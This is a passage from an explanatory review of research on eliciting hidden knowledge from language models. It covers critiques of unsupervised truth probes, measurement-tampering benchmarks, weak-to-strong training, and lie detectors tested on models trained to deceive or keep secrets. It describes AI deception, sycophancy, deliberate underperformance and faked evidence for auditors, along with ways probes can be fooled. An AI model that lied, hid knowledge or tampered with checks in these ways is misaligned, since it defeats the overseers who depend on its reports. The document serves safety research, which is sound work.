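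That stage assumes that people are unsure about the things the model knows better than they do. In the vault example, people would be confidently wrong, so an accurate simulation of them would be confident too. Developers could still detect the human simulator by asking questions that people know they can't answer, such as how an unfinished experiment will turn out, provided that the model uses the same feature for both kinds of question.

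The choice also has to remain correct when the vault searches for plans that the probe rates highly. Burns agreed that the existing method wasn't robust enough for that kind of optimisation, but thought that a truthful model would be very useful even if nobody optimised against it.

CCS assumes that the model has already overcome ontology mismatch. According to Burns and colleagues, the method needs a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, so the model must be able to judge whether a statement is true and must actually do so as it reads. To judge a sentence about a diamond, it has to connect its own concepts to the ordinary meaning of "diamond". CCS only searches for the result of this translation and can't do the translation itself. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space but never works out whether "the diamond is in the room" is true,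 the probe has nothing to find. ARC's predictor also takes video and actions as input, not sentences.

Burns took this worry seriously, citing MuZero, a game-playing AI whose concepts have no connection to language. But Burns expected language models' concepts to have that connection. If a prompt contains many difficult questions, each followed by a correct answer that no human knows, a good enough model should continue with correct answers, and to do that it has to detect that the earlier ones were true. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in this way, but much of that probability came from cases in which developers would first have to adjust the model's prompt or training.

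Christiano agreed that other truth-like features would be a small problem if truth had a very simple representation, such as a single direction. But in that case, he said, honest answers would also be much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and a supervised probe with a complexity penalty should find them too. He therefore thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth, and that whether the probe is trained with labels mattered less. He thought honesty was more likely than not to be the simpler strategy, at least for some time after models surpass humans, but it was much less clear to him why a model would represent statements simply when it understood things that people don't.

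## Whether unsupervised probes find truth or something else

The case for contrast-consistent search (CCS) assumes that few features of a language model besides truth have the logical structure it searches for. Critics replied that a great many other features do, and that CCS tends to find whichever is most prominent in the activations.

### Every yes-or-no feature fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, such as whether q has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) for the text that ends in "Yes" and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) for the text that ends in "No". Its loss on each question is

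L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The first term is zero because the two h's cancel, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss. But this probe outputs h(q) for every question, so its answer is "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. Replacing each output p of any trained probe with 1 − p, for both texts of any chosen questions, leaves the probe's loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from one by 0.1, and the probe is as confident as before. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss, under which outputs near 1 count as just as confident as outputs near 0.) Choosing which questions to flip can therefore produce any set of answers with the same loss.

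The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that gradient descent would find them. Which probe training finds depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that this bias favours knowledge, so they tested what CCS finds in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

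Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 probes with each method, starting from different random values. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. An ordinary probe trained on labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

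Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that relies on the word needs a feature that combines it with the answer. Let *a* be +1 if the answer in the text is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let *b* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product *ab* has opposite signs for the two texts in a pair, as the loss requires. It also averages zero over all the texts that say "positive", so normalisation doesn't remove it. Truth has the same form: if *t* is +1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, a text is true when *at* = +1. If the activations contain both products, the loss doesn't favour *at* over *ab*.

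Real datasets don't have the word "banana" added to them, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to state Alice's view five times to produce a clear effect. The researchers also point out that the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than tracking anyone's belief.

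A third experiment avoids that explanation because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. In the prompt, Alice is an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for those texts but did well on other topics. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the human simulator, but its results are the least consistent. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL didn't show the effect.

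The probes were also sensitive to harmless changes of wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation and careful research. If CCS detected what the model knows, this instruction shouldn't matter much. It also isn't clear which prompt a developer should trust on questions without known answers.

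### Negation, and what would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simpler material, using LLaMA 30b's activations on short factual sentences paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Its average output was 0.990 for ordinary sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, although only about half of each kind were true.

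Normalisation is supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from putting all the ordinary sentences on one side of its threshold and all the negated ones on the other. But the probes in the reported results were small neural networks, which can use differences that remain after normalisation makes the two groups' averages equal. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust flexible probes than the linear ones in the original paper.

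Probes trained on labels also did badly with negation. They classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy but got only 37–41% of the negated versions right, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and another set of negations to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better normalisation wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Let x be a sentence and C(x) the claim that people commonly believe it. For any coherent set of probabilities,

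Pr(x and C(x)) + Pr(not x, or not C(x)) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" or for "most people believe this" can therefore be perfectly consistent. Checking more laws of probability would rule out some features, but it wouldn't single out truth.

Even a probe that is always right might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own. Levinstein and Herrmann take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it for its task, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence for only the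 first condition. ARC's informal tests for knowledge also require the feature to lower the model's loss, which is close to Harding's second condition.

Some researchers deny that language models could have beliefs, since the models only predict which words come next. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses a goal with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and whether a given model does so is mostly an empirical question.

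If models do have beliefs, CCS can't measure how strongly they hold them. Outputs of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing probes on chance events. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a good probe should give "the ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4.

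Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four conditions for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, logically coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. CCS trains a probe for one kind of coherence but doesn't train it to meet the other three conditions.

### How much the loss contributes

Scott Emmons argued that the CCS loss adds little to the simpler methods that Burns and colleagues had also tried. Splitting the pairs along their main direction of variation is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS, so most of CCS's performance comes from using paired texts. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later got similar performance by rewriting CCS as an eigenproblem,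 a standard calculation that finds the best direction without gradient descent.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reported that untrained linear probes with random parameters averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. They beat chance partly because the scoring never goes below 50%. Roger argued that researchers should compare CCS with this baseline instead of with 50%. Burns agreed about the baseline but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

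Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones so it couldn't reuse their directions. The idea came from Nora Belrose of EleutherAI. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. Burns had expected only a handful of truth-like features. Roger replied that combinations of these directions often work as well, and that including or leaving out each of the 20 already gives 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates.

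But the twenty directions may not represent twenty different features. Suppose that all true statements lie near the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones near (−1, −1, …, −1). The coordinate axes are perpendicular, but each one classifies every statement correctly, so they all give the same answers. Burns thought something like this explained the result. Roger's data fit this explanation, because removing the single direction between the average true statement and the average false one reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. Roger's experiment didn't test whether the directions disagree on questions that people can't answer, which is what matters for ELK.

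Another of Roger's results is more damaging to the original explanation of CCS. On new questions, the probes' loss was sometimes above 0.2, a level a probe can reach by giving the same answer to everything. The probes often rated both answers true or both false, and were accurate only because they tended to rate the right one as more likely. Outputs of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", for example, are badly inconsistent but still average out to a "Yes". Burns said he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that developers could include the hard questions in the unlabelled training data. That may be a good way to use the method, but defending CCS this way means giving up the idea that it works by finding something with the logical structure of truth.

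### Repairs

One way to keep probes from picking up distracting features is to remove those features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. In the banana experiment, the "Banana" texts would ideally form one cluster and the "Shed" texts another. Within the first cluster b is always +1, so the product ab is the same for every text that says "positive", and subtracting the average removes it. The truth feature remains because the cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

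Cluster normalisation helps with distracting features, but not with choosing whose knowledge to read. On a set of common claims, CCS with cluster normalisation on Mistral-7B was right 65% of the time with the default prompt and 74% and 76% with two others. Normalising by cluster gave no real benefit. The authors conclude that there was no distraction to remove, because the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself, and that their method can't separate general knowledge from simulated knowledge.

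CCS had also performed poorly on autoregressive models, which predict text one piece at a time and include most modern chatbots. Belrose and Alex Mallen found a way to improve its accuracy on these models, and Bashkansky and colleagues reproduced the improvement. But higher accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't address the theorem.

CCS also depends on a balance between "Yes" and "No" among the correct answers, which developers can't check without labels. Burns and colleagues used datasets in which about half the correct answers were "Yes", and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method performs worse when the answers are imbalanced. Normalisation is again the cause. In the earlier example, an activation was 10 or 0 depending on the last word, and 1 higher if the text was true. If every correct answer is "Yes", all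 the "Yes" texts have a value of 11 and all the "No" texts have 0, so subtracting the averages leaves zero everywhere and removes the information about truth.

### Labels that predict one another

By 2025 the most successful label-free method no longer used a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true/false labels that make sense together according to the model. The score of a labelled dataset D is

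U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other labelled examples. The sum measures mutual predictability. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose there are four claims to label: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The two claims in each pair contradict each other, so they must get different labels, which leaves four possible labellings. The method picks the one in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because the model can then best predict the labels from one another. The model has also learned what "harmless"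 means, so nobody has to decide which end of the scale is which, whereas with CCS someone does.

Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels or show them to it as examples. These are the accuracies on four tasks, using Llama models:

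| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where they came from individual crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on copies of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another AI model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained on human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths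 and coding.

The blog task matters most for ELK because people recruited for the study got only 60% right, so ICM must have drawn on something other than the opinions of people like them. But people are merely unsure about such questions, whereas they would be confidently wrong about a hidden theft. TruthfulQA does include questions with popular but false answers, and ICM mostly chose the true ones. Even so, somebody knew the true answers, and the model's training data may well have included them, so a simulation of a well-informed person would have scored just as well.

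Wen and colleagues accept that many features are logically consistent, and they propose mutual predictability as the remedy. This rules out arbitrary labels but doesn't obviously rule out labels that match Alice's opinions, because a person's opinions can also be highly predictable from one another. ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't connect with the question. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

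*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, supports a more general defence of such methods. Any finite set of data fits many rules, so every learning method, including training on correct labels, needs an inductive bias. The paper argues that ICM, debate and similar methods all maximise, exactly or approximately, the joint probability of a model's behaviours, and so use the pretrained model as their bias. They succeed if that model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data, which explains why they work so well on familiar tasks. On ELK's hard cases, however, the defence also depends on the assumption that a model trained largely on human writing leans towards the truth where human writers would be mistaken.

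### Harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested label-free methods on data chosen to be less convenient. The methods included CCS and bootstrapping, a relative of ICM that needs less compute. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels again using its earlier labels as a guide. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled questions.

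When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that the character's opinion is more prominent to the model. In statements by politicians, the competing feature, political leaning, was already in the data. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a combination of many probes, which didn't help reliably on other data.

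Imbalanced data again caused problems when the researchers trained the methods to recognise malicious computer commands from examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as a developer's data might well be. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. No method that learned from those examples exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled questions reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. On maths problems, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but not when they were all incorrect, although normalisation should remove information about truth in that case too.

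The third test mixed maths with political value judgments, which the methods should have given middling scores. Instead, every method was about as confident about politics as about maths. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct. These labels were coherent and easy to predict from one another, and they expressed one group's views.

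Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM itself, and some of their mixtures are artificial. But they could measure these failures only because they had the right answers. A developer who uses a label-free method because nobody knows the answers would see confident, consistent output whether or not the method had failed.

### Whose beliefs the probe reads

The human simulator in ARC's 2021 report is one of many viewpoints a model might represent. When the camera shows a diamond that a thief has already taken, a model might represent its own prediction, what the owner would conclude, and what a security engineer would conclude. Each viewpoint can give definite and internally consistent answers. Burns hoped that developers could list such features and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many for this to work, because a model that predicts internet text benefits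 from representing the beliefs of different cultures, political groups and famous people. They think the problem will remain under stricter consistency checks, since a well-simulated believer would pass those too.

Neither side has counted these features in a large model, but recent evidence confirms that role-play can mislead a probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They then tested whether eight existing lie-detection probes would flag the falsehoods or track the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given under the same persona. The researchers could identify these failures because they knew which answers were false, but an owner facing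 a hidden theft would have only the probe's output to rely on.

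## Experiments on models whose hidden knowledge is known

To test a method for ELK, researchers need a model that knows something its answers don't reveal, and they need to know what that is. So they train or prompt a model to know something it doesn't say, apply a method that has no access to the secret, and compare the result with what they planted. Researchers call a model built to have a particular fault a model organism.

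Many of these studies score a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so to use the probe, a developer still has to choose the score above which a statement counts as true.

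Another common measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the performance of an untruthful or ignorant source, and the ceiling is what the model achieves with correct labels.

Researchers can plant a fact in a model and mark its answers only if they can state the fact themselves, so the hidden fact is nearly always something people have a concept for, such as a sum, a word or the user's gender. A model trained on human text usually has that concept too. The experiments can therefore show whether a method finds the truth when the model also represents a false answer, but not what would happen under severe ontology mismatch, where the model has no ready-made version of the human concept.

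### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models far less capable than current ones. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. For addition, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 45 + 31 = 76 and accepts 45 + 31 = 86.

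The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using Bob's. The truth and the model's output coincide in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Only testing on Bob's prompts reveals which it learned, much as only a hidden theft distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator.

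Most of the probes followed the truth. The best probe was trained with labels and read each question with both possible answers attached. Its AUROC on Bob's hard questions was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Bob's prompts erased little of the model's knowledge, since a probe trained on correct labels in those prompts did almost as well as one trained in Alice's.

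Probes on the middle layers usually predicted the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, so adding the unlabelled hard questions made it worse. Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging Bob's answers as anomalies instead of correcting them, and achieved an AUROC of up to 0.95.

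These models were easier to probe than a deceptive model might be. Training taught them to state the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have made the truth unusually prominent in their activations. Training also never rewarded them for hiding the truth from a probe.

### A SmartVault in Python

The closest copy of ARC's SmartVault is a set of short computer programs that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research produced for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three checks then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and the text it displays. In one example, the protector rewrites the code behind the shine and text checks, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that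 is just as hard. All three checks indicate that the diamond is still there, although it is gone.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict the results of the checks, then looked for ways to make it detect whether the diamond was really there. They had 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never fool the checks, and 20,000 untrusted ones. For the untrusted programs, the methods received the check results but not whether the diamond was really there. The researchers scored each method by its AUROC in distinguishing programs where all the checks were right from programs where all the checks were wrong.

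The best technique used examples of tampering that had partly failed. If two checks report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them, and people can see this without knowing how it happened. The researchers trained a probe to tell programs whose checks disagreed from trusted ones, and hoped it would also recognise tampering that made every check wrong. Its AUROC was 0.93. The paper describes the best techniques in one place as nearly matching a probe trained on the right answers and in another as not close to it.

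The technique did less well on the other three datasets. One contained stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may fake the evidence an auditor will see. The tampering probe was the best method there but was still far from perfect. No technique beat the simplest baselines at judging whether a function was correct from the tests it passed.

The researchers' post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, presents tampering as probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. They expect it to be easier than the general problem partly because failed tampering attempts may leave evidence. ARC's contest rules had deliberately ruled out help from such evidence by assuming a hard case in which hidden tampering has nothing recognisable in common with visible tampering. In the diamond programs, the two have a lot in common because the researchers generated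 both from the same 76 templates for difficult actions.

The researchers also wrote the tampering by hand. No AI searched for programs that the detector would miss, whereas a vault that searches for highly rated plans would do so. The model didn't have to work out what people mean by "diamond" either, since the word is in the code.

They did take one precaution against the human simulator by using small models they had trained to predict the checks, instead of asking a large chatbot whether the diamond was there. They thought that in difficult cases the chatbot would answer with what people believe, because it had never seen text in which the right answer required superhuman understanding.

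### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Collin Burns, who had introduced CCS, next worked on an experiment in which the supervisor knows less than the model it trains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small OpenAI model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels.

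A student from the GPT-4 family, trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. The researchers could often raise this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a central step in training chatbots.

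A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the performance gap. It would be the equivalent of a human simulator, as Burns and colleagues discuss. With unlimited data, ordinary training should produce this student. In practice, the students copied only some of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the method's main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

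Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. This is encouraging but may not carry over to human supervisors. Little in a GPT-4 model's training rewards predicting how a much smaller model goes wrong, whereas a future model will probably have a detailed representation of human judgment, which would make people easier to imitate. The students' training data also included human text with good answers to similar tasks. Burns and colleagues point out both differences, which make the experiment easier than the real problem.

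Some errors in human feedback follow a simple rule that a model can easily learn, such as approving of whatever agrees with the user. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to deal with such errors by telling the model about them. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator who will judge it. When developers use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training and hope that the model behaves accordingly.

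In their first experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political articles labelled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for articles under the new label "UNBIASED". Another AI model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels and 49.4% when their labels were assigned at random. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles.

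In the second experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one, where *s* measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the label described an evaluator with *s* = 0. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and in three of nine the model stayed as sycophantic as before.

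Neither experiment tests ARC's 2022 objection that a model trained this way might settle on an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but still misses some tampering. In the arithmetic task, every evaluator with *s* below 1 rewards the right judgment more than the wrong one, so training had rewarded honesty many times and the model only had to extend that pattern. Training would not reward honesty about a hidden theft, because the theft would fool every evaluator in the training set.

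### Lie detectors, and whether the models were lying

Much of the recent work studies lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They judged each new reply by the probe's average score over its words, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of ordinary chat replies. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

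Liars' Bench, a harder test that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes some of the benchmark's less obvious lies, in which a model may deny knowing an answer after the user mentions a harmful purpose, choose a different answer from the one it normally gives, or contradict its established self-description. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only one probe, trained on the benchmark itself, detected the false denials of hazardous knowledge.

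Such results may understate how well the detectors work, because some of the models may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying. One model was supposed to be hiding its knowledge that the user was female, but on new tasks it assumed the user was male in 23% of cases.

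They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. One of these models believes its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that it needs the feminine form and writes "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. On new tasks where the belief was relevant but not necessary, the better of the two base models used it 78% of the time.

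Cooney and colleagues tested these detectors on lies they had prompted a model to tell and on lies they had trained it to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5 here too.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
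|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked trained lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its threshold was so poorly set that its classifications were hardly better than guesses. The kind of lie was part of the problem, because the first and third detectors also did poorly when the researchers gave a model the gender secret in its prompt instead of training it in. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted secret, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training seems to have caused that probe's drop in accuracy.

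Another AI that read the models' written reasoning did much better on trained lies, at 0.82. But the comparison favours that AI, because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers can't show that a model believes what it denies without some other way to detect the belief. They can therefore test lie detectors only on beliefs that are readable somewhere, and the knowledge in ELK's hard case might not be.

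Lies may be easier to detect in more capable models. In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, though one could still be useful as one of many tools in an audit. They didn't train any model to evade the detectors.

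Results from later in 2026 are better but raise doubts about what probes contribute. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes to test whether eight models were denying a hidden goal that they had. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately did badly at maths. But a score based on the model's self-report did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the best probes. Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition described in *The Geometry of Lies*, had a similar result. The winner of its track for methods with access to the model's internals scored the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript.

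### Models that keep a secret

A lie detector judges whether a reply is honest, but the SmartVault's owner also wants to know the truth. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models to study how to recover knowledge that a model hides. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the third answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

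The researchers first checked that the models could use what they were hiding. For example, when they asked the first kind of model to give hints about any word it liked, it should have kept choosing the secret one. The models did about as well on such tasks as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-keeping data, because training on a narrow dataset can leave traces in the activations that make a secret unrealistically easy to find. (The model that sometimes took a female user for a man, in Cooney and colleagues' survey, was one of these.)

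A smaller language model then played the auditor and tried to guess each secret using various tools. Tools that read the audited model's activations improved the guesses, but in every setting the most effective tools used only the model's text. This matters because outside auditors usually have no access to a model's internals before its release, as Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025. The auditor had a large advantage because it knew what kind of secret to look for.

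Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same models to test a more general tool. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that they trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model under investigation on some text and record its activations.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "What is the secret word?", preceded by a placeholder for each recorded activation.
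3. Insert each activation **v** at its placeholder, early in the oracle's processing, by replacing the oracle's own activation **h** there with **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖.

The formula rescales **v** to the same length as **h**, so that activations from different places all have a size the oracle can handle. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the ones that had produced the activations. None of the training activations came from a secret-keeping model.

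It still found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. It found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. It did at least as well as the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Of all these tools, an activation oracle is the most like ARC's reporter, because it takes a model's internal state and a question and answers in human language. It also has a version of the reporter's problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls text inversion. The oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then answer as anyone who had read that text would. The human simulator does much the same with the predicted video. When people can answer the question from the text, such an oracle looks just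 as good as one that reads the model's thoughts.

Bauer and colleagues tried to make this shortcut less useful. They had another AI split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. This change and several others raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but it still often made things up. Asking repeatedly helps. On the secret-word test, when at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but the attempts agreed that often in only 19.4% of cases.

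Agreement between attempts wouldn't expose an oracle that consistently reported what a human would think. The secret-word test can't expose it either, because the word never appears in the text, so a reader wouldn't know it. To distinguish this oracle from one that reports what the model knows, researchers would need cases in which the text strongly suggests a wrong answer and the model knows the right one.

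### A second personality

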